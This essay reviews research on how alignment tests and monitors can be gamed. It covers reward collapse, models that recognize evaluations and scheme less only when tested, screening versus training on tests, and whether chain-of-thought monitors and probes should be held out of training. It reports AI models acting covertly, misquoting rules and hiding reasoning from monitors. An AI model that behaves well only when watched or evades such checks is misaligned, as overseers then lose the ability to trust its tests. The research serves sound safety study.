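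A model rewarded for consistency can learn to give the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science problems with a majority reward, which is given to attempts whose final answer matches the most common one. After 846 steps, the model answered "0" to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct result each time, but all its attempts ended in "0", so they earned the full reward. On competition mathematics, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a majority reward raised agreement faster than a reward for correct answers did, without a matching gain in accuracy.

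According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this kind of training can help at first and then collapse, much as the gold score rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A safeguard may have to be in place early. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a large enough bonus for exploration kept a small model from settling on one letter in a multiple-choice test, but in some settings the same bonus did not help a model that had already settled.

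The researchers could see the failure because these experiments used questions with known answers. On a contested moral question, a model might converge on "it depends on your perspective", and there would be no answer key to reveal the problem.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model can also give the same good answer to every prompt in a test because it recognizes the test. The best evidence on this comes from training against scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal that the developer didn't intend). In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for such behavior, trained two OpenAI models to follow written rules against scheming. They measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, not consistency or values in general.

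The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The evaluation used 26 test setups and more than 180 environments, well beyond the situations in the training data. In some of the remaining failures, the models cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify what they did.

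The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that this complicates the result, because causal tests in the study by OpenAI and Apollo showed that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers acknowledged that removing scheming and teaching a model to conceal it "look the same from the outside", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

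Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test and does so 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 10 percent of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 9 percent. If training raises recognition to 80 percent, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, even though the model acts covertly just as often as before when it doesn't recognize a test.

Under the same assumptions, recognition alone could explain o3's fall from 13.0 to 0.4 percent only if the trained model recognized at least about 97 percent of the tests. That share seems high for models that wrote about being tested "often", so the training probably had a real effect too. But a model may recognize more tests than it mentions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored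 better on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

In the OpenAI and Apollo study, models also wrote about being tested much more often after further reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, with no anti-scheming training. That increase can't be a side effect of anti-scheming training, and it doesn't measure how much of the fall in covert actions was genuine. But it means a later version of a model might score better on the same test even if nobody had trained it to be safer.

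Later work on OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions, found that the effect depends on the kind of training. Versions from pretraining rarely wrote about being tested. The model did this much more often after fine-tuning on example answers, less often after direct preference optimization, and more often again after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Consistency tests may be especially easy to recognize, because they ask about values directly and in a fixed format.

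### The missing experiment

There is less direct evidence of Goodhart effects on value-consistency scores than on chain-of-thought monitors and probes. In several of the experiments on monitors and probes, researchers trained on the measure and tracked both its score and the misbehavior. The consistency studies here come close to this. Some trained models to respond alike under different framings, but on facts, harmful requests or planted faults rather than values. Others rewarded agreement and found that accuracy did not rise with it, but they only looked at agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

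A more direct experiment would start with questions on which a model takes a clear and defensible position when asked plainly, such as whether a seller should disclose disappointing trial results. Before training, the researchers would divide the different ways of framing these questions into two groups. Rewordings, translations and remarks about the user's opinion might be used in training, while sales roles, leading questions and requests for a long leaflet would appear only in the tests. The researchers would train several copies of the model, for different lengths of time, to give consistent answers across the first group. They would compare these copies with controls trained for the same lengths of time on their own answers to the plain questions.

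At each stage, they would measure three things:

- agreement on new questions under the framings used in training
- agreement under the unseen framings, with refusals counted separately
- consequential choices, in which the model edits a product page or decides whether to send customers a warning, and acting on its stated position would cost sales that it has been told to increase

If all three improved together, the training would probably have strengthened something general. If only the first improved, the model would have learned the framings. If the first two improved but the model's choices stayed the same, it would have learned to talk consistently. A training score that kept rising while the model's choices got worse would be the strongest evidence of a Goodhart effect.

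The experiment would be feasible with open models. Detecting an increase from 70 to 80 percent in choices that match the stated position would take about 290 independent tasks for each of the two models, with the usual 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Results would probably vary between training runs, so each setting would need several runs. Writing tasks that the model can't tell from ordinary work would be harder, because a model that recognized the tests might act on its stated values only during them.

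## Testing finished models instead of training on the test

A developer can also keep a test out of training and use it only to decide which finished models to release. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argues that this differs in kind from training on the test, which changes a model until it passes. Screening discards the models that fail without changing any of them. His argument concerns alignment in general, not value integration, and uses invented numbers.

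### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, and 10 percent of them would produce an aligned model. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. The developer picks a recipe at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another recipe.

Of 1,000 such runs, 100 would produce aligned models, and 90 of these would pass. The other 900 would produce misaligned models, and 90 of these would also pass. So half of the models that pass would be aligned, compared with a tenth of all models.

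If the developer trains on the test instead, and a small change to the parameters would let almost any misaligned model pass, training may make that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the share of aligned ones would still be 10 percent. MacDermott concedes that the 10 percent figure is a judgment, because it depends on the path training takes. The 50 percent figure for screening follows from the assumptions.

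He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker who will receive a million pounds. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first who can do it probably speaks French. If you put the sentence and the prize on a poster beforehand, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

Screening requires more training runs, however. Only 18 percent of runs produce a model that passes, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average, and there is a 14 percent chance that the first ten all fail. For a developer who can afford only three runs, the chance that all three fail is 55 percent. If the developer then releases the last model anyway, it has only a 1.2 percent chance of being aligned. Over all outcomes, a developer who follows this policy releases an aligned model 23 percent of the time. That is better than the 10 percent from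 a single untested run, but much worse than the 50 percent from training until a model passes.

### When training on the test is the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott restates the problem in odds, meaning the number of aligned models for each misaligned one:

odds after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative the test is. In MacDermott's example the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds after passing are even.

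Training on a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base rate, the share of all models that are aligned. The probability that a model that passes the test is aligned depends on both. The table gives invented examples.

| Use of the test | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Aligned, among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, no effect on the base rate | 10% | 1 | 10% |
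| Training, modest improvement | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Training, larger improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Training, test still partly informative | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Training, test now favors misaligned models | 10% | 0.84 | 9% |

If training on the test makes it completely uninformative, training beats screening only when it raises the base rate above 50 percent. If the test keeps a likelihood ratio of 3, a base rate above 25 percent is enough. In the last row, misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, at 95 percent compared with 80 percent. The reply suggests this could happen if a test rewarded models for admitting few mistakes, because a mostly honest model would admit its small faults while a deceptive one would admit none.

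Training on the test is more attractive when the budget is tight. Nearly every model trained on the test passes at the first attempt, so a developer who can afford only three runs should compare the new base rate with 23 percent rather than 50. For a developer who can afford only one run, training on the test is better if it raises the base rate above 10 percent.

The reply also argues that timing matters, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fake a good result. Rewarding the result might then shape the model's values before it learns to fake. If those values persist, the finished model could be aligned even though the test no longer distinguishes it from a model that is faking. This is a conjecture about how values form, and I would not rely on it much without experiments. Behavior can at least improve while a test becomes less informative, as happened in some of Wong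 and colleagues' runs with a probe penalty.

Acting on this comparison is difficult because nobody can observe the base rate. If every model passes, the test results look the same whether 60 percent of them are aligned or 20 percent, so the developer has to rely on theory or on another test that training has not affected. With screening, the pass rate is itself evidence of the base rate. If a test is known to pass 10 percent of misaligned models and fail 10 percent of aligned ones, and 18 percent of models pass, then about 10 percent of all the models are aligned.

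### Weak tests and pairs of tests

MacDermott's figures for the test may well be optimistic, since nobody can calculate them without an independent way to tell which models are aligned. He accepts that if only 1 percent of training recipes produce aligned models, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, screening raises the share of aligned models to about 2 percent. It would take seven independent tests of that quality to raise the share above 50 percent.

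Combining tests is more promising when each test is good. With the same 10 percent base rate, suppose the developer has a second test with the same error rates as the first. If the tests are independent, meaning that among aligned models, and also among misaligned ones, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds that a model passing both tests is aligned become 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Only 9 percent of runs pass both, which raises the average number of runs needed to about 11.

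This gain depends on the tests having different errors. Suppose some misaligned shop assistants pass a consistency test because they recognize its format, and half of them also recognize the second test. Among models that passed the first test, the second then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the share of aligned models from 50 to 64 percent. If the same models pass both tests, the second adds nothing and the share stays at 50 percent.

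Training on one test can also create new shared mistakes, as it did with the judge models in Wong and colleagues' experiments. These mistakes can lower the likelihood ratio of a second test kept for screening.

### Attempts with a common cause

The calculation so far treats each run as an independent draw from the list of recipes. In practice, the same people write the recipes, using the same theories, data and network design. A developer can save money by repeating only the last stages of training from one pretrained model, but this makes the attempts even more alike.

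A commenter on MacDermott's post expects the recipes' outcomes to be highly correlated, because alignment may be easy, in which case many recipes work, or hard, in which case practically none do. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth of the recipes work or that none do. The average base rate is still 10 percent, and a model that passes at the first attempt has the same 50 percent chance of being aligned.

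But a developer who keeps trying recipes until a model passes now gets an aligned one only about 35 percent of the time. If a fifth of the recipes work, 69 percent of the models that pass are aligned. If none work, a misaligned model will eventually pass anyway, so the figure is 0 percent. The average of the two cases is about 35 percent.

Each failure makes the bad case more likely. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance that the tenth is aligned is 21 percent, even though the test is as accurate as before. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every recipe works and a 90 percent chance that none does. Screening until something passes then yields an aligned model 10 percent of the time, which is no better than releasing the first model untested.

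So the number of discarded models matters, and a developer who reports only that the released model passed has left out important evidence. A developer should also learn from the failures. The reply to MacDermott recommends using good tests on trial runs to identify bad recipes, then dropping them. This is sensible, but it means test results now guide the search for the next model.

### Choosing by score, again and again

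MacDermott acknowledges that ordinary model development differs from random sampling, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a passing one.

Choosing the highest-scoring model can undo the benefit of screening. As in best-of-n selection, a large pool may well contain a misaligned model that outscores every aligned one because it recognizes the test. If such models are rare, a developer who accepted the first model to pass would seldom pick one.

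Using the same test many times also causes adaptive overfitting, in which a model's score overstates its real performance because people chose the model based on earlier scores on the same questions. This can happen even if no model trains on the test.

The effect is easiest to see with random answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone fills in many answer sheets by flipping a coin. They could keep the sheet with the highest score, or they could take all the sheets that scored above 50 percent and answer each question the way most of those sheets did. The table gives the approximate expected scores.

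| Answer sheets | Best single sheet | Majority of the sheets above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

On new questions, every one of these would score 50 percent. The best single sheet's score is only a little too high, because the coin flips fixed its answers before anyone saw a score. For k sheets and n questions, the error is of the order of √(ln k / n). The majority vote's score is much more misleading, because each sheet's score gives a little information about the correct answers and the vote combines it. Its error grows roughly as √(k / n) until the score approaches 100 percent.

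A team that tries several hundred small changes to a recipe and keeps every change that happened to raise the score is combining hints in a similar way, even though no developer would submit coin flips.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a test with less of this error. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout. It uses two sets of examples from the same source: a training set, which the developer can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can read. When the developer asks how well a model does, the algorithm takes these steps:

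1. It computes the model's average score on each set.
2. If the two averages are close, it returns the one from the training set. The developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It answers no more questions once the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, which gives the algorithm a property called differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal data. Replacing any single example in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any answer, so a developer can't tell whether a particular example is in the set and therefore can't fit a model to it.

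Suppose the developer asks about m models, and at most B of them overfit the training set enough to use up the budget. To keep every answer within τ of the truth, except with probability β, the number of holdout examples has to be of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √B,

apart from a slowly growing factor. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so a large enough holdout set can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out the corresponding limit: the number of bad hypotheses can grow only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

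In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50 percent. When the analyst consulted the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

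The formal guarantee is much harder to use than the experiment suggests. With the theorem's constants, testing 1,000 models with a budget of 10, an error of at most 10 points and 95 percent confidence would take about 17 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. A developer with a few hundred carefully written value questions would also have to use looser settings, which the proof doesn't cover.

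The same work includes a simpler argument for revealing less about test results. Suppose a test result has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misleading for any model chosen in advance. Ten pass-or-fail answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so the model a developer chooses after seeing them has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a badly misleading result. A hundred answers can form too many sequences for this argument to help, but if the process stops after two failures, only 5,051 sequences are possible. Scores reported to one decimal place reveal much more information per test.

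### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of keeping a prediction competition's public ranking accurate when participants can use their scores to improve their next submissions. Its mechanism reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is one point and a developer's best recipe has scored 80. Two new recipes score 80.6 and 74, and the Ladder reports 80 for both. A third scores 82.3, and it reports 82. The developer never learns that the first change may have helped slightly and the second did harm, so the developer has few hints to combine.

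For k submissions and n test examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most of the order of

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3),

and that no method can get below the order of √(ln k / n). An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by √(k / n). Leaving out the constants, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 submissions give about 12 points for the Ladder, 3 for the theoretical minimum and 100 for an ordinary leaderboard, whose scores could then be meaningless. With only 100 submissions, the Ladder's bound is 11 points and the ordinary leaderboard's is 10, so the Ladder's guarantee helps mainly when people use a test very heavily.

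Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets the margin automatically by checking whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. They simulated an attack like the majority vote above on a test with 4,000 labels. The attack badly biased the ordinary leaderboard but hardly biased the Ladder. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, with no statistically significant differences. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already accurate. The evidence that it prevents a misleading ranking comes from the simulation.

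Later work found weaknesses that matter for a company with many teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes about M/ε³ test examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten teams that share their results would count as ten accounts, so keeping the error within 10 percentage points would take about 10,000 examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

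### What happened on public benchmarks

People who reuse benchmarks have mostly not taken these precautions, and the damage has been smaller than the theoretical worst case. The evidence comes from image recognition and prediction competitions, and none of it concerns values or deception.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models kept almost the same order. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If overfitting to the reused tests had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because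 they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder.

A larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided the problem of matching difficulty by using data from Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. The study compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions and found little or no sign of substantial overfitting, even in a competition with about 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. A position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), describes such results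 as deeply surprising.

Among the exceptions, one competition with a large gap had a public test set of 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In a third, the organizers had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring and shows several competitions in which public and private scores diverged widely. But it selected the competitions with the largest average gaps, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

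The good results have several explanations. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, add that models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. If a hundred models are nearly the same, testing all of them is little more likely to produce a high score by luck than testing one.

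ImageNet was also protected by the size of its test set. Mania and colleagues calculate that its 50,000 test images could measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95 percent confidence, if all the models had been chosen in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. By the same kind of calculation, a test with 500 prompts could measure only about five models to within 5 points.

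### Why integration tests may be different

Many integration tests are much closer in size to 500 prompts than to 50,000 images, because people have to write realistic situations and agree on what an honest response would be. Developers can use a small set heavily. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the nonprofit ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks in its abstract reasoning test by 2024, and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. For comparison, if 10,000 people answered 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the best would score about 69 percent.

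The similarity between models keeps a test set useful for longer, but it also makes screening less effective because the developer's attempts are less independent. If every version of the shop assistant comes from the same pretrained model and has the same hidden fault, testing fifty versions won't find a sound one.

A more basic problem is that a language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognize a test and behave better because of it. The checks described above would not detect this, because Recht and colleagues made a new test in the style of the old one, and Kaggle compares two halves of the same collection. Suppose the shop assistant is honest in 95 percent of test conversations and 60 percent of real ones. It would score about 95 on both the old test and a new one written in the same way, so the comparison would show no overfitting. Thresholdout and the Ladder have the same limit,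 since they guarantee only that a score is accurate for examples like those in the test.

Recht and colleagues distinguish error caused by adapting to a test set from error caused by a difference between two data sources. Evaluation awareness causes the second kind, and collecting more test prompts of the same sort doesn't reduce it. Evaluation awareness also lowers the likelihood ratio that screening depends on. If recognizing the test lets 80 percent of misaligned models pass instead of 10 percent, the share of aligned models among those that pass falls from 50 percent to 11 percent, even though nobody has trained on the test.

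## Keeping some measures out of training

Screening finished models helps only if the test still distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, so developers have to decide early which measures to train on and which to hold out. They use a held-out measure only to evaluate models, never to train them or pick their training data. Nearly everyone in this debate wants to hold out some measures, but they disagree about which ones and how much harm training on the others does. Their main worries are scheming and reward hacking, and the experiments they cite deal with those problems, or with lying or hallucination, not with values in general.

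### The strictest rule

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposed the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools used to inspect that process. The developer of the shop assistant could grade the assistant's replies to customers, but could not base any of the grade on its chain of thought or a deception probe. Mowshowitz argues that people need these tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so the developer stops seeing the behavior that most needs watching.

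One reader of the essay defended this reasoning with a story about aliens who conquer the earth, scan people's brains and execute the disloyal. After ten thousand years, people might have evolved thoughts that look loyal on a scan. But someone whose ancestors had never faced a scanner couldn't decide to think nothing disloyal while inside one. Other readers pointed out that language models can do some of their thinking without writing it down, and can often multiply two numbers this way. A model might therefore leave a short thought out of its chain of thought even if developers followed the rule and never trained on that text.

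*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a weaker rule. A company could train on interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internals) once, provided that it ran its evaluations on the old version of the model and kept that version as available to the public as the new one. The paper argues by analogy with natural selection. Each round of capabilities training creates new bad behaviors, training on the tools removes the ones they detect, and after many rounds the behaviors that remain are the best hidden. A single round would select for hidden behaviors much less strongly. However, one reinforcement learning run already contains thousands of small rounds, so the rule would need to define "a single time" carefully. Finding no problems in the old version is also little evidence about how the extra training changed the new one.

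### Whether internals deserve a special rule

Neel Nanda thinks the strict rule is too broad. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all alignment training applies optimization pressure to some proxy, a measurable stand-in for the behavior that developers want. By current convention, it is fine to train on behavior and bad to train on the chain of thought, and hardly anyone trains on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this and wants researchers to settle the question with experiments. He calls the special suspicion of internals an isolated demand for rigor, a standard that people apply only to what they already distrust.

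Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, replied that the standard isn't isolated, because the whole idea depends on having a held-out detector. Behavior is the last step in a causal chain. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought, and a developer who has made the chain of thought unreliable can still check the model's internals. After training on internals, no earlier step is left to check. If the bad behavior is then no longer detected, an obvious possibility is that the model has learned to hide it in its internals too.

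Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques, which may not all fail together. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones fail, and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work if all probes fail. He also doubts that there is much to protect yet. He trusts no existing lie detector, and he regards the interpretability results that Anthropic had recently begun to put in its system cards as experimental. He considers the chain of thought more clearly worth protecting, since it is easy to read and obviously useful.

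Schoen and Nanda also disagree about who should have to show whether a method causes obfuscation. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it does, but he thinks the company should have to show that it doesn't. His example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI adopted without publishing evidence that it leaves the chain of thought intact. Schoen has seen versions of o3 from before its safety training, and their reasoning lacked the most extreme repetition of odd phrases, though he doesn't claim this proves that deliberative alignment made the reasoning worse. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test whether a method causes obfuscation, and that he would probably assign someone to do it. But he would also want evidence that any tool the method damaged had been worth having.

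Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between research and commercial use. An experiment on a small open model doesn't use up any company's held-out measure, but training a commercial model on the same probe might. Nanda thinks companies are unlikely to do this soon because they would have to change highly optimized training software for an uncertain gain. A commenter estimated that the change would take only a few days. If the commenter is right, a published method could reach commercial training quickly, which would make Schoen's concern about the burden of proof more pressing.

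### A test that nobody trains on

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Nanda that good behavior in training is only a proxy for good behavior in high-stakes use, which is what people care about. So he sees no strong principle that allows training on behavior but forbids training on the chain of thought. But he insists that developers must keep some test, and anything even remotely similar to it, out of training, because otherwise they can't make a good case that the model hasn't learned to fool the test. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate and would like several such tests.

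Under Kokotajlo's condition, the shop assistant's developer could train on a deception probe as long as the chain of thought was not trained on and didn't share the probe's weaknesses. Mowshowitz's rule would forbid that. Replacing the training monitor with a different language model given the same instructions would not satisfy Kokotajlo's condition, because the two models are far too similar.

Other researchers would consider training on nearly every measure. They argue that companies already train on proxies and that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest. If the proxies are accurate and of different kinds, each will miss some misbehavior, but little will escape all of them, and training may rarely produce the kinds that do. On this view, being honest is the easiest way for a model to satisfy a reply grader, a probe and a CoT monitor at once.

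Schoen objects that this is a prediction, and that nobody could check it without a measure kept out of training. Machine learning researchers hold out data for this reason. He would accept a decision to give up the held-out measure only from people who admitted they were in a desperate position. Defenders of the broader approach answer that a developer can also reason about the training setup in advance, as Kaufmann and colleagues do when they ask whether two rewards conflict. They add that parents don't avoid teaching a child good behavior in some situations just so they can test the child there later. They concede that the comparison isn't a clean argument. It is also weak because parents see their children in many situations they never planned, while a developer may see a model mainly through the measures it was trained on.

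When a monitor flags a reply, one compromise is for the developer to describe what went wrong, write a general principle that would rule it out, and train the model on examples of following that principle, rather than penalize the reply itself. If the monitor catches the shop assistant planning to flatter a seller, the principle might be that a customer's financial interest doesn't change the evidence. Supporters hope this training also reaches cases the monitor missed. But the developer is still using the monitor to choose training data, so the monitor no longer counts as held out. Some supporters would use this approach for sloppy work and reward hacking but not for scheming, because they think a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

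Schoen also worries about routine training on the chain of thought. A company that does this to fix minor product complaints may lose the evidence it would need in a real case of scheming, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

### When two measures fail together

A held-out measure helps only if it fails in different cases from the measures used in training. Suppose 100 aligned and 100 misaligned models pass the training measure. An independent check catches 80 of the misaligned models, and a correlated check catches 20. If each check also wrongly rejects 10 aligned models, 82 percent of the models that pass the independent check are aligned, compared with 53 percent for the correlated check.

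A developer could easily mistake one check for the other. Suppose the 100 come from a pool of 1,000 misaligned models, and the training measure caught the other 900. The independent check catches 80 percent of both groups, or 800 models. The correlated check catches 780 of the 900 and 20 of the 100, so it also catches 800. The independent check is better on the models that the training measure missed, but developers have the fewest labeled examples of those models.

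Two measures can fail together in two ways. They may share blind spots from the start, for example if both are probes that the same team fitted to lies a model was instructed to tell. Or they may start with different blind spots but both become less accurate when a model is trained against one of them. Comparing their errors before training reveals the first problem but not the second.

A proposed experiment would test whether training a model against one detection method weakens the others. Researchers would take several detection methods and a set of models with planted faults, then train a model with a penalty for bad behavior that one method detects. They would measure how much the bad behavior declined and how much worse the other methods became at detecting the remaining cases. A control trained for the same time without the penalty would show how much of the decline in detection would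 have happened anyway. The figures in this table are invented and give the percentage of bad cases that each method catches.

| Method | Before training | After ordinary training | After training against probe A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90 | 85 | 15 |
| Probe B, fitted to other data | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| CoT monitor | 80 | 78 | 70 |

Probe B and the monitor looked equally good before training. After training on probe A, probe B lost 45 points compared with the control and the monitor lost 8, so the monitor would be the better measure to hold out when training on probe A. The result might not hold in reverse, because training against the monitor could damage both probes. With six methods, the researchers would therefore need six training conditions, each with several runs.

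Successful training would make the results harder to interpret. If the bad behavior fell to 2 percent of 1,000 replies, only 20 cases would remain, and a detection rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The remaining cases might also be harder to catch, even if the model's way of representing them hadn't changed. To distinguish harder cases from changed representations, researchers can run a probe on the same text twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. A developer who finds that the representations have changed can fit a new probe, but that won't help much if the text no longer contains the evidence.

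Keeping a language model that judges replies out of training may not keep it accurate. In Wong and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking, training against one judge also made the three they had kept out much less accurate. A developer shouldn't count a second judge model as an independent check until someone has tested it.

### Which kind of measure to save

Probes look easier to replace than CoT monitors. A developer can set aside probes fitted to other data or other layers, and can fit new ones after training, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for hardcoded answers. CoT monitors all depend on the same text, so if training has removed a motive from that text, another monitor can't detect it there. Training against a probe also doesn't take away something human auditors were using, because people can read a chain of thought but not raw activations. Some researchers conclude that training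 on a probe is more reasonable than training on a CoT monitor.

Schoen's argument about causes seems to favor the opposite choice, since internals are the last place left to look. The two arguments conflict less if the developer trains against a single probe and never refits it, because that may leave other ways of reading the activations intact.

A new probe also needs new labels. Taufeeque and colleagues could label hardcoding reliably because it is visible in the code. Nobody can label value integration that way, so a developer who spoils a value probe may have no trustworthy examples to build another from. The claim that probes can be replaced is therefore well supported for behavior people can check, but much weaker for values.

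Evidence from a model's internals may also fail to persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that an alarming probe score would not by itself lead a company to withdraw a profitable model, even if the method were well supported. People would want to see the model do something they could recognize as bad. A held-out probe can still help investigators find prompts where the model misbehaves, and it could support one interpretation of an ambiguous act, such as apparent sabotage of research. Redwood Research adds that investigators shouldn't search too hard for incriminating prompts, because with enough optimization they might make any model look misaligned. That would be a Goodhart effect in the opposite direction, because the search would be optimizing for evidence of guilt.

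Consistency tests produce behavioral evidence, and developers can replace them by writing new prompts, but they resemble what companies already train on. Developers routinely reward honest, even-handed replies, so a new set of value questions may fail Kokotajlo's requirement even if no model has seen the questions. A model may also recognize the test format. The most useful consistency tests to hold out would look like ordinary work, such as having the shop assistant update a product page after a disappointing trial. A record of what the assistant did over months of real sales would differ even more from its training, but the developer would get it only after release.

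For the shop assistant, the chain of thought and a set of realistic tasks are the best measures to keep out of training. A probe is also useful if the developer has good labels for it. But the chain of thought can lose its value as a measure even when the developer keeps it out of training.

### What companies do now

OpenAI's stated policy is narrower than Mowshowitz's rule. Its May 2026 announcement about accidental grading, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, says "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL". This does not rule out fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning, as in deliberative alignment.

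On September 28, OpenAI published more general guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should keep unalterable records of what agents do and track how often models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

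The thresholds could become targets. If a company measures test recognition by counting remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", and changes its training until the count falls below the limit, its models may still recognize tests without mentioning it. A measure based on differences in behavior between tests and real work would be harder to satisfy this way.

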